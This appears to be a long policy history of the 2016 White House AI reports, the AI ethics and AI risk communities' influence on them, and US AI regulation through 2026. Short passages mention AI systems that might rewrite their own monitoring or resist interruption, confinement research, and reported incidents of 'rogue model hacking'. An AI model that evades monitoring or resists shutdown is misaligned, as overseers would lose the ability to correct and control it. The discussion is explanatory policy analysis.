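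The five works that the task force cited in Strategy 3 also lean towards the other community. One is the Future of Life Institute's open letter on research priorities, which the task force quoted at length. Another is by Roman Yampolskiy, who had written to OSTP about the shortage of safety researchers. None is by the organisers of the New York symposium.

Strategy 4 of the research plan ends with a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The task force wrote that AI systems might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", making substantial changes to their own software. The plan made this a subject for federally funded research, although the council's October report treated the intelligence explosion, which such self-improvement would drive, as a speculative idea that should hardly affect policy.

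A system that rewrites itself might change its goals in the process, deliberately or by mistake. The task force listed four lines of research:

- Self-monitoring: the system includes a part that checks whether its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals.
- Confinement: engineers keep a system from being released while they evaluate it.
- Value learning: the system infers what its users want, as Bostrom's institute had also proposed to OSTP.
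- Values that provably resist self-modification: a mathematical proof guarantees that the system's values will survive any changes it makes to itself.

Each of these compensates for a weakness in another. A system that can rewrite its software might also rewrite the part that monitors it, which is a reason to want a proof that it will keep its values. But such a proof helps only if the values are the right ones, so value learning has to work as well. Confinement gives engineers time to check, but only while they keep the system confined. These problems are close to the ones MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were working on, and the task force described them without the October report's references to science fiction.

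The plan came with no money. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015 and expected to spend $1.2 billion in 2016, but the council did not say how much of this went to safety or ethics, or how much should. It left each agency to set priorities that fit its mission and budget, and it did not rank the seven strategies, so an agency could spend all its AI research money on more capable robots and still follow the plan. The task force's main recommendation was that agencies work out together how to carry out the plan. It noted that new funding programmes "may need to be established", which would be up to Congress and the next president.

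## How each community reached the White House and judged the result

The AI ethics community had much better access to OSTP's public events than the AI risk community did, but the council cited the two about equally in the October report. Each community also had a former colleague or co-author among the officials who led the work.

| Measure | AI ethics community | AI risk community |
|---|---|---|
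| Organised an event | Crawford and Whittaker co-chaired New York; Calo helped organise Seattle | Nobody |
| Spoke at an event | Several people in Seattle, Washington and New York | Mallah, on the Pittsburgh day that OSTP did not co-sponsor |
| Works cited in the October report | 4 | 4 |
| Requests that resemble recommendations | Fairness in federal systems; ethics teaching | Monitoring of AI progress |
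| Colleagues among the officials | Ed Felten | Jason Matheny |

Organising an event, speaking at one and knowing an official are all forms of access. A citation shows only that officials found a work useful for some point. Influence is harder to establish, because it means officials wrote something they otherwise would not have. Proving it would require drafts, minutes or the officials' own accounts. The National Science and Technology Council thanked "everyone who contributed" without saying who wrote what.

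### Organisers and speakers

Crawford and Calo (2016) mentioned in an October article in Nature that they had helped to organise the workshops, which gave them some say over the subjects and speakers. Nobody from an AI risk organisation had a similar role. OSTP may not have intended this imbalance. Its co-hosts were universities and professional societies with lecture halls and a large local audience, while MIRI and the Future of Life Institute were small non-profits. The ethics community had also worked with OSTP on its big data events two years earlier.

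Google and Microsoft employed people in both debates. Of the 26 speakers in Pittsburgh, Dario Amodei and Sarah Loos worked for Google, and Eric Horvitz and Jeannette Wing for Microsoft. Those at the New York workshop included Meredith Whittaker of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind and Kate Crawford of Microsoft. Hanna Wallach, who spoke at the Washington workshop about errors in data on people, also worked for Microsoft.

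These employees did more than defend their companies. Crawford and Whittaker gave a speaking slot to Latanya Sweeney, who criticised Google at an event that Google supported. Even so, each company had more people in both debates than any civil rights group or AI risk organisation.

None of the 26 Pittsburgh speakers appears in press accounts of the New York evening, though some may have been among the roughly 100 experts who met privately that day. Felten is the most likely person to have followed both discussions closely, because his office co-hosted both workshops. Among the outside researchers, Tom Dietterich did the most to connect the two subjects. In Washington he explained the bias in arrest records, and in Pittsburgh he discussed how systems could handle unforeseen situations.

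### Whose work the council cited

The count of four works for each community depends on which works are included. Works are counted by subject, regardless of who wrote them. Stuart Russell, for example, belonged to the AI risk community, but the council cited his textbook only for a definition of AI, so it is not counted. The count also omits the administration's own reports on big data and three sources on the shortage of women in computing. Including those three would raise the total for the ethics community, which argued that the people who build AI overlook harms to others.

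| | AI ethics community | AI risk community |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | ProPublica on risk scores; the civil rights technology group Upturn on predictive policing; Moritz Hardt on false names; Anupam Datta and colleagues on black-box testing | A review of past AI predictions by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues; the Future of Life Institute's Puerto Rico conference; Müller and Bostrom's survey; "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
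| Doubtful cases | Stanford's One Hundred Year Study; Jason Furman's New York speech; a magazine article on missing crime statistics; Human Rights Watch on autonomous weapons | A professional society's panel on long-term AI; a paper on forecasting tournaments; DeepMind on autonomous weapons |
| Total | 4 to 8 | 4 to 7 |

The council relied on all four of the clear ethics works in its fairness chapter, as evidence that systems can discriminate or as a way to find out whether they do. It cited three of the four AI risk works in a passage on forecasting, where it was mainly interested in when General AI might arrive. It described the Puerto Rico conference as a meeting of experts "to predict the future of their field", although the title in its own footnote identifies it as an AI safety conference. The council cited only "Concrete Problems" for its discussion of danger, and Amodei and his co-authors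 had deliberately left superintelligence out of that paper.

Access to the White House was neither necessary nor sufficient for being cited by the council. Crawford had co-chaired a White House event, but the council cited none of her work. The *AI Now Report* may have come too late to be cited. MIRI organised none of the events and had no speaker at them, yet the council cited the review of AI predictions, which MIRI counted as one of its own papers.

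### Requests and recommendations

Some recommendations resemble what each community had asked for. Crawford had said in Seattle that programming students should learn ethics, and the council recommended this for schools and universities. It also wanted federal agencies to check that their systems were fair. It did not take up the *AI Now Report*'s proposals to protect auditors legally or to design systems with the people they affect. The recommendation closest to the AI risk community's requests was to monitor milestones. The research on value alignment that MIRI wanted is in the research plan but not among the 23 recommendations.

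The request that most closely matched a recommendation came from neither community. Stephen Smith, replying to OSTP for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had asked for "a discipline of AI Safety Engineering", and the council recommended working towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". Nobody can be sure that Smith's request led to the recommendation, because speakers in Pittsburgh had said much the same thing to the same officials.

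### Felten, Lyons and Matheny

Felten already knew the ethics community's concerns before the workshops. He co-wrote "Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 law review article, with researchers including Joshua Kroll, Solon Barocas, David Robinson and Harlan Yu. Barocas also helped write the *AI Now Report*, and Robinson and Yu had set out the civil rights case on big data in 2014. Robinson also helped write the Upturn report that the council cited.

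The article is about how to hold a secret algorithm to account, a problem the council also faced. Publishing the program may expose private data or help people cheat, and reading it may still not show how a particular person's case was decided. Felten and his co-authors proposed using cryptography instead. An agency first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes its decision rule without revealing it. After each decision, the agency supplies a mathematical proof that this rule produced the result from the person's data. Anyone can check the proof, so the agency cannot secretly apply a different rule to people it dislikes.

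A rule that an agency applies consistently can still be unfair. The risk scores used in Florida might be applied consistently and still wrongly label black defendants high risk more often than white defendants. Someone would have to define fairness before anyone could prove that a system is fair. But the article's idea is close to the council's remark that a developer can sometimes publish enough for people to judge the risk of bias while keeping the rest private. The council did not cite the article, and Felten may have contributed the point himself. If so, the ethics community's presence at the workshops explains less of the fairness chapter than it seems to.

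Terah Lyons, the subcommittee's executive secretary, also co-directed the whole White House AI initiative, according to the Obama Foundation's *Terah Lyons*. After leaving the White House, she became the first executive director of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies had announced in September 2016. CNAS's *Terah Lyons* lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union among its founders, so she worked there with organisations from both debates. That later job is not evidence of who had access to her in 2016.

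Matheny was the AI risk community's most important link to the government. He had worked at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, where he studied existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. His official biography, CSET's *Jason Matheny*, confirms that he co-led the research plan but mentions only "Oxford University" for his time at the institute, so a reader could easily miss the connection.

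He also stayed in touch with people who shared these concerns. On 7 August 2016, between the last workshop and the October report, he spoke in Berkeley at a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often treat AI risk as a priority. The programme entry, EA Global's *Government Driven Science & Technology* (2016), notes that he had held three other posts at IARPA before becoming its director in 2015, so he was an experienced official as well as a former colleague of Bostrom's.

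The two documents differ roughly as one would expect from the people in charge. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that wrote the October report, in which the council explained unintended discrimination carefully and gave superintelligence little weight. Matheny co-led the task force that wrote the research plan, which includes research on systems that rewrite their own software. The two men may have shaped these differences, but both documents had many authors. Matheny shared his role with Lynne Parker, and Felten's subcommittee had requested the plan, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

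### The Frontiers Conference

On 13 October, the day after the October report was released, Obama promoted it at the White House Frontiers Conference, which Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh co-hosted. According to the Computing Research Association (2016), the White House had timed the two reports to coincide with the conference, and the research plan received less press coverage. The White House expected more than 700 participants, according to Campus Technology's *President Obama Talks AI, Space Exploration and More at Carnegie Mellon U* (2016).

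AI was one of the conference's five subjects, under the heading "National Frontiers". In its announcement, preserved by The American Presidency Project, the White House promised a discussion of how to "responsibly harness the potential" of AI. The three speakers it named for this part of the conference were Fei-Fei Li, who had co-hosted the Stanford workshop; the governor of Pennsylvania; and Obama's chief of staff. None belonged to either community. A Carnegie Mellon University schedule also lists a talk by Michael Walker of DARPA on a contest in which programs automatically find and repair security flaws.

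Obama joined a panel on health and medical research instead of one on AI. Pittsburgh Magazine's *5 Things I Learned About AI at President Obama’s Frontiers Conference* describes an AI panel whose themes were the public good, uncertain regulation and a changing workforce, much as in the October report. After spending the summer listening to people who worried about AI, the administration presented the result at an event about innovation.

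### MIRI's verdict

MIRI called the October report "very promising". It was pleased that officials had acknowledged the debate about AI risk, recommended research on longer-term capabilities, discussed how to forecast AI progress and listed the problems from "Concrete Problems". It quoted without objection the council's statement that superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

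In its next newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute republished, MIRI called the report and Obama's remarks in Wired "a major development". MIRI had a reason to emphasise good news, because it was still $160,000 short of its fundraising goal and opened the same newsletter with an appeal for donations.

But the enthusiasm was probably sincere. Two years earlier, the White House had published a long report on big data without meeting anyone from the AI risk community. Now a government council had described the intelligence explosion in its own words, and a president had answered questions about Bostrom's book. MIRI had also asked for little. Andrew Critch had requested research, conferences and a calm public debate, but no regulation. Bill Hibbard was disappointed because he wanted the government to monitor powerful AI systems around the world.

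### The "blind spot" in Nature

Crawford and Calo were less satisfied, though they hardly discussed the report itself and proposed no changes to its recommendations. They wrote that the workshops had revealed a "major blind spot". Hospitals, courts and employers already used AI systems, but researchers had no agreed method for assessing how these systems affected people over time.

Crawford and Calo described three existing responses and found each useful but insufficient. Under "deploy and comply", a company releases a product, follows the law and industry practice, and fixes problems when people complain. With "values in design", developers ask future users what they care about and build the system accordingly. This usually assumes the system will be built, so it gives little help in deciding whether to build it. The third response, thought experiments, includes superintelligence and the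 question of whom a driverless car should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Crawford and Calo objected that people debating that question tend to overlook larger ones, such as whether to spend the money on public transport instead.

They proposed a fourth approach, "social-systems analysis", which would study how an AI system might affect everyone concerned, at every stage from its conception to its regulation. Researchers would draw on philosophy, law, sociology and other disciplines, and consult the people affected.

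Their best example is a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well for most patients but recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as needing further care, and the program classified them as low risk.

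An ordinary test would have missed this error. Developers usually set aside some of the old records and check whether the program predicts them correctly. The asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care, so the dangerous prediction would have counted as correct. Finding the error required knowing how the hospital treated asthma, which supports Crawford and Calo's case for studying institutions as well as software. The example belongs as much to AI safety as to AI ethics, because it is also an accident of the kind that Amodei had described in Pittsburgh. The designers wanted to protect patients, and the data led the program to do the opposite.

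The Chicago police used software to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. Crawford and Calo cited a study which found that the people the software picked out became more likely to attract police attention, but crime did not fall. The remedy might be to stop using the software, which nobody would learn from measuring only its accuracy.

Crawford and Calo's claim that fears about the future were distracting researchers is less convincing. They observed that many researchers who rejected the idea of a technological singularity still supported putting relatively untested systems into hospitals and courts. Fear of superintelligence cannot have distracted these researchers, and enthusiasm for the technology, commercial pressure and a lack of training in social research all seem likelier reasons for their support.

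They also misjudged one piece of work from the other community. As an example of "deploy and comply", they cited Google's proposal for a "red button" to stop an AI system that seemed to be getting out of control. Their source was a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, and Bostrom had described the same research to OSTP as a way to keep very capable systems from resisting interruption. Armstrong and Orseau were trying to solve a problem before any product needed the solution, rather than adding a button to a Google product after complaints.

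### The comparison with Europe and Britain

Five researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, made a broader criticism. *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017) compared the October report with two others from 2016, a draft from a European Parliament committee and a report from a House of Commons committee.

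| | United States | European Parliament committee | House of Commons committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | AI in general | Robots and the AI inside them | AI and robotics |
| Regulation | Adapt existing rules | Review existing law and consider new law, especially on liability | No rules for the whole sector yet; develop principles |
| New public body | None | A European agency for robotics and AI | A standing commission on AI |
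| Research strategy | Detailed plan | Call for more funding | None |

Cath and colleagues praised the American workshops, public comments and research plan, which neither of the other committees could match. They also approved of the council's call for a more diverse AI workforce, but thought the council relied too heavily on private companies. They compared fitting AI into existing regulation to putting "new round pegs into old square holes", and expected self-regulation to favour industry's goals over everyone else's.

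They also complained that the council wanted systems to be transparent but recommended no way to achieve this, and that it called for unbiased data without saying who had the authority to declare data unbiased. They supported ethics courses for engineers but warned that governments might use the courses to hand responsibility to companies and citizens.

Cath and colleagues cited research indicating that regulators would need to go beyond transparency. This included "Accountable Algorithms", Felten's own article, which they used to criticise a report whose subcommittee he had co-chaired. Felten evidently knew about stronger methods than the ones the council recommended. Why the council left them out is unknown, but it may have been because they were still experimental.

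Cath and colleagues preferred the European committee's bolder approach, in which a new agency would advise governments and register all smart robots, but noted that the draft did not explicitly cover AI without a physical body. A robot carer would have needed registration, but the software that scored defendants in Florida or screened tenants probably would not. The stricter proposal would therefore have changed little about much of what the AI ethics community objected to. The British committee, like the American council, wanted light regulation. It proposed a commission at the Alan Turing Institute, an employer of the five researchers, who called this an excellent suggestion and disclosed their connection to the institute.

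### In defence of light regulation

The council did not oppose regulation in general, but it wanted officials to ask first whether existing rules covered a risk, then whether AI required any change to them. Its model was the Department of Transportation's quite strict approach to drones. A rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, below 400 feet, within the operator's sight and never over people. The department planned to relax these limits as evidence of safety accumulated.

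Driverless cars show why the council preferred to proceed gradually. Human drivers in the United States caused about one death per 100 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of their driving m hundred million miles without a death would be e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5 percent when m is about 3. So a company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death before it could say with 95 percent confidence that its cars were no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need more than eight years to do this, and a major change to the software might mean starting again.

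A regulator that demanded such proof in advance would have kept driverless cars off the road for years, even if they were much safer than human drivers. The council instead recommended that companies share more safety data. Near misses are far more common than deaths, so regulators could learn from them sooner. The council also wanted senior technical experts at the agencies writing the rules, because officials who do not understand a system cannot regulate it well, even with strict laws.

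This defence works for cars and drones because regulators already oversee them and can order a recall or ground an aircraft. Nobody had comparable powers over risk scores used in court, and the agencies that dealt with poverty and work had little technical capacity. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the Department of Labor had a research budget of $14 million, compared with more than $30 billion at the National Institutes of Health.

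The council also appealed to public opinion, reporting a "general consensus" among people who had replied to OSTP that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable at that time. Its only source was the blog post in which Felten and Lyons had released the responses. Most respondents may well have held this view, and MIRI did not ask for regulation either. But Kentaro Toyama and Boeing's Manuel Beltran had both proposed licences, and Smith's association had suggested considering limits on automated decisions. The council did not mention these proposals when it described the consensus.

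OSTP's lack of regulatory power is a weaker excuse, because the council could recommend that Congress or another agency write binding rules. White House officials came closer to doing so in their December remarks on hiring software.

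## What became of the report's advice and forecasts, 2017 to 2026

Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2017, 100 days after the October report came out, so most of the 23 recommendations fell to officials who had not written them. When Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker opened a second AI Now symposium that summer, they said that the White House process "has stalled" and that OSTP was no longer active in AI policy (Crawford and Whittaker, 2017, *AI Now 2017 Symposium*). They added that the new Treasury secretary had said AI's effect on jobs was not even on his radar, although the White House had published a long study of the subject in December 2016.

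The research plan fared better. In 2018 the administration asked for comments on it and received nearly 50. None of the commenters wanted to drop any of the seven strategies, so the National Science and Technology Council kept them all in its 2019 update and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry and others. The update still lists fairness "by design" and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among its research subjects. Both communities' research interests therefore survived a change of president and party, at least on paper. But the council again set no specific research agendas for the agencies, and it deliberately left out advice on regulating AI.

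OSTP also invited different people to its May 2018 summit on AI for American industry, which had over 100 participants. The council's description mentions officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and business leaders, but no civil rights groups or other non-profits.

### Fairness in the government's own systems

Recommendation 16 had asked federal agencies to take extra care that systems used in important decisions about people were effective and fair. In October 2017, the AI Now Institute (2017) went much further, calling on the public institutions responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to stop using "black box" systems immediately and move to systems that outsiders could audit or review.

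Courts and Congress acted before the White House did. In May 2017, as Crawford and Whittaker reported, a judge in Texas ruled that teachers had a due process right to challenge an algorithm's ranking of their performance, the kind of appeal Ryan Calo had asked about in Seattle. In December 2018 Congress passed the First Step Act, which required the Justice Department to use risk assessment in federal prisons and to validate its tool every year. In its 2021 review, the department found that the tool overestimated general reoffending by some minority groups and underestimated violent reoffending by others. The department published this evidence, the sort Recommendation 16 had called for, because the law required it to.

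In December 2020 Trump ordered agencies to list their uses of AI and follow a set of principles. In October 2022 OSTP published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It says people should be protected from unsafe systems, algorithmic discrimination and abusive data practices, should know when an automated system is in use and why it reached its result, and should be able to turn to a human instead. Unlike the October 2016 report's recommendations on fairness, the blueprint also covers private employers, lenders and landlords. But OSTP still could not write binding rules, and the blueprint had no legal force.

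The strongest version of Recommendation 16 followed President Biden's executive order of October 2023. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies for the president, told federal agencies to test any AI that affected people's rights, look for and reduce discrimination, and give people a way to contest decisions. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to make each system comply or stop using it, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

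Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April 2025 his budget office replaced the 2024 rules with new ones that kept testing, impact assessments and appeals for "high-impact" systems but dropped the separate duty to reduce discrimination. Trump later signed an order against what he called "woke AI" in government, so officials also had to watch for a kind of bias that the AI ethics community had not raised as a concern.

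Federal agencies had firmer rules for their own AI systems in 2026 than in 2016, though weaker ones than in 2024. Recommendation 17 did worse, because it concerned states and counties that buy AI with federal grants, and both sets of rules cover only the federal government's own use. A county could still buy a risk-scoring tool for its courts without meeting them.

### From milestones to model testing

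Recommendation 10 called for the subcommittee that wrote the October report to watch for milestones on the way to General AI. In June 2018, NITRD reported that the subcommittee had been "reconstituted" as the implementation arm of a new Select Committee on AI. The committee's charter, from the National Science and Technology Council, gives its purpose as improving federal research and development, which is a different task from watching for General AI. A new working group on AI research sat under the subcommittee, and one of its chairs was Henry Kautz, who had described tracking food poisoning through Twitter at the 2016 Washington workshop.

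The Department of Commerce eventually took on something closer to that job. In 2023 it created an AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give the government access to major new models before and after release. According to the James Madison Institute, many other leading laboratories made similar commitments in May 2026.

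These agreements also carried out part of Recommendation 12, which said industry should keep the government informed of its progress. Officials tried four versions of this idea over ten years.

| Year | Who informs the government | What they provide | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Industry in general | News of progress and of milestones that are close | No |
| 2023 | Developers whose training runs use more than 10²⁶ operations | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Yes, until January 2025 |
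| 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI at first | Access to major new models | No |
| 2026 | Developers of models with advanced cyber abilities | Access up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Disputed |

The main weakness of Recommendation 12 was that it relied on companies to volunteer news. The 2023 version corrected this by letting Commerce demand the information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. The 2024 agreements improved on reporting by letting government staff test models themselves. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not make the test results public or cover every leading company.

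The October report had also suggested telling the public about AI progress when appropriate. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). A general halt leaves outsiders more dependent on companies' own accounts. It also goes further than withholding particular results that officials may have good reason to keep secret, such as a method for breaking into hospital computers.

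### The executive order of June 2026

The fourth version began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software alarmed officials, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register.

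Under the order, officials develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models exceed it. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will exceed the threshold. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let the partners repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

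This gives the government much more than the council requested in 2016. Officials who can run a model can learn things that its developer may not know or may prefer not to mention. But the order is also narrower, because the test covers only cyber abilities. A model could become much better at designing other AI systems, the skill that would drive an intelligence explosion, without crossing the threshold. The test doesn't cover discrimination either. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of some systems before use, but it was still a bill when the Congressional Research Service described it in July 2026.

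OSTP ran the 2016 initiative, but under the 2026 order the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency design the framework. They consult officials including the president's science adviser, who is traditionally OSTP's director.

The Congressional Research Service said the procedure could fail if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the danger. Collecting sensitive details about models on federal computers would also give foreign spies an attractive target.

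Another gap is open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration left them out of its framework. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for advanced open models from China. A 30-day head start helps defenders only if attackers cannot already download a model that is just as good. Recommendation 11 was for the government to monitor AI in other countries, which matters more when Chinese developers have no reason to join the framework.

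### The dispute about licensing

The order expressly states that it does not create a licensing system, under which a company could not release a product until the government approved it. J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security on 8 June that the order could not lawfully have created one anyway. The president would need authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress, and the order cited no such law. Heath expected courts to block any attempt without plausible legal backing.

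Four days later, the Department of Commerce used export control law to restrict Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's model for the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but Americans lost access too, probably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality quickly enough. The models returned on 1 July.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime. The decision apparently followed a report from Amazon that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. Officials had no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous, and they acted after customers had begun to rely on Fable. Under a normal licensing system, Anthropic would at least have known the standard in advance.

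OpenAI's case is better evidence of licensing because the government intervened before release. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

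Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, concluded that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. He repeated the charge that October in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

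Conner's description fits a few weeks that summer, when the government had removed one company's models from the market and decided when another could sell its own. It is less certain that the description still fit by December. Both episodes came before officials finished the framework in August, so they do not show what happens to a company that declines to take part in it. Conner also conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His main complaint was that Congress had set no rules for such decisions and given companies no clear way to challenge them.

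People with very different views of regulation worried that the government would abuse control over AI models for political ends. The James Madison Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, had warned in May that any checkpoint for AI models would become a tool of political power. Conner imagined the White House giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. To prevent such abuse, the institute wanted to keep testing voluntary, while Conner wanted Congress to define the government's powers in law and let courts review their use. After June, the voluntary approach looks weaker, because a company cannot easily refuse a request from a government that can take its product off the market.

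### Safety engineering

Recommendation 19 asked AI and safety professionals to work towards a mature field of AI safety engineering. The federal government helped by keeping safety in its research plan, and NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* lists safety among the strategies that guided agencies' spending on AI. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and in 2024 it began co-operating with Anthropic and OpenAI on testing.

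Government policy then moved away from safety as the Pittsburgh speakers had meant it. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from safety, such as making systems follow human values, to security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. A memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June 2026 is a partial exception. It calls for AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is close to what Felten had asked for in Seattle, but it applies only to systems that the national security agencies adopt.

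The field had grown, as Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers showed, but it had not become the mature engineering field that the council wanted. Conner mentions numerous recent incidents of "rogue model hacking". In a mature engineering field such as aircraft manufacturing, companies would not be allowed many comparable incidents.

The incidents are also evidence against the council's summary of AI safety as giving machines common sense. Language models in 2026 can easily explain why nobody should put a wet mop into an electrical outlet, but developers still have trouble ensuring that these models stay within set limits.

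### The forecasts after ten years

In its covering letter, the council called it very unlikely that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. That period ends in October 2036, so the forecast could still prove right. But half the time has passed, and it is much harder to defend than it was.

Suppose that "very unlikely" meant a 5 percent chance, spread evenly over the 20 years. The chance of getting through each half without General AI would be √0.95, or about 97.5 percent. An official who had learned nothing new since 2016 would now put the chance for the remaining ten years at about 2.5 percent. The official could accept that figure only by believing that the past decade brought no sign of General AI being closer than the council thought, but several of the signs the council listed have appeared in that time.

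| Sign named in 2016 | The council's example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Broader, less structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housework as well as a person | Present in software, but no such robot |
| Unified methods | One method for problems that used to need several | Present |
| Transfer learning | A model trained on English and Spanish that quickly learns Chinese and French, or Russian poetry | Present |

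The council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow systems and General AI, partly because each task seemed to need its own method. That reason mostly no longer applies. Conner describes the most advanced models of 2026 as general-purpose systems. Developers first train such a model to predict text, and the patterns it learns help with translation, programming and many other tasks. Karvonen and Marks tested models of this kind on job applications, and Silva and Oduro used them to sort tens of thousands of research papers, two jobs that would probably have needed separate systems in 2016.

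Transfer learning has gone beyond the council's example. Current language models can often do a new task from written instructions, without further training.

The housecleaning robot has not arrived. Some robots can do particular chores, but none matches a person at the full range of them. This is weaker evidence against General AI than it may seem, because the council defined General AI by cognitive tasks, and housework also requires dexterity. A machine could match people at every kind of office work and still be unable to make a bed. Signs that General AI is approaching also do not prove that it has arrived, since a machine can do many cognitive tasks well without matching people at all of them.

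The council correctly expected AI to play a growing part in both cyberattack and cyberdefence, but it discussed this as an application of Narrow AI and did not include it among the milestones. In 2026 the ability came with a general-purpose model, and this ability, rather than any of the three signs, led the president to act.

The council's advice that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on policy depended on having plenty of time. Obama had also expected people to see General AI coming and work out how to handle it. The signs did appear early enough to notice, but the government spent much of the decade without a settled plan for responding to them. By June 2026 it was using export controls, which were designed for another purpose, against a model that was already on sale.

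### Where the participants went

Crawford and Whittaker turned their symposium into the AI Now Institute, which opened at New York University in November 2017 with the American Civil Liberties Union as its first partner. Safety was one of the institute's four subjects, but Whittaker complained that discussions of AI risk tended "to focus on the distant future". Whittaker helped to organise a walkout by Google employees in 2018 and left Google the next year. In 2021 she became an adviser to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which had not been on the 2016 subcommittee. She has led the organisation behind the messaging app Signal since 2022.

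Other members of the AI ethics community, which had organised events for the White House in 2016, joined OSTP. Rashida Richardson, who had been the AI Now Institute's policy director, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped to found the research field of algorithmic fairness, both went there in 2021. Venkatasubramanian worked on the *Blueprint*.

Terah Lyons worked through the Partnership on AI instead. It gave civil society groups regular contact with the technology companies, but no power over them. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change how the companies behaved.

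The AI risk community gained at least as much. Jason Matheny founded a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University in 2019, worked in the Biden White House from 2021, and became head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation, in 2022. RAND staff advised officials preparing the October 2023 order. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", became head of safety at the Commerce Department's new institute. In 2016, only one speaker on the Pittsburgh programme had come from the community's own organisations.

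Dario Amodei joined OpenAI soon after speaking in Pittsburgh, left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which he still runs. He had once used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain accidents, and now controlled one of the systems that worried officials. They could ignore him far less easily than a small non-profit, but could also punish him more easily. The Department of Defense has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February 2026 and wants to designate it a "supply chain risk". Conner suspects that hostility towards the company also influenced the export controls, though he offers no direct proof.

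In January 2025, Trump revoked the order that contained both the reporting rules the AI risk community valued and the basis for the protections against discrimination the AI ethics community wanted. The 2026 order restored some government access to advanced models, mainly for cybersecurity, but did not restore any of the provisions on discrimination.

Outsiders also found it harder to learn what the government was doing. In 2016 anyone could write to OSTP, which published all 161 responses within seven weeks of the deadline. The administration finished its framework for testing models in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*), and the two sides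 reached an agreement in September. In November the White House's cyber office still declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.
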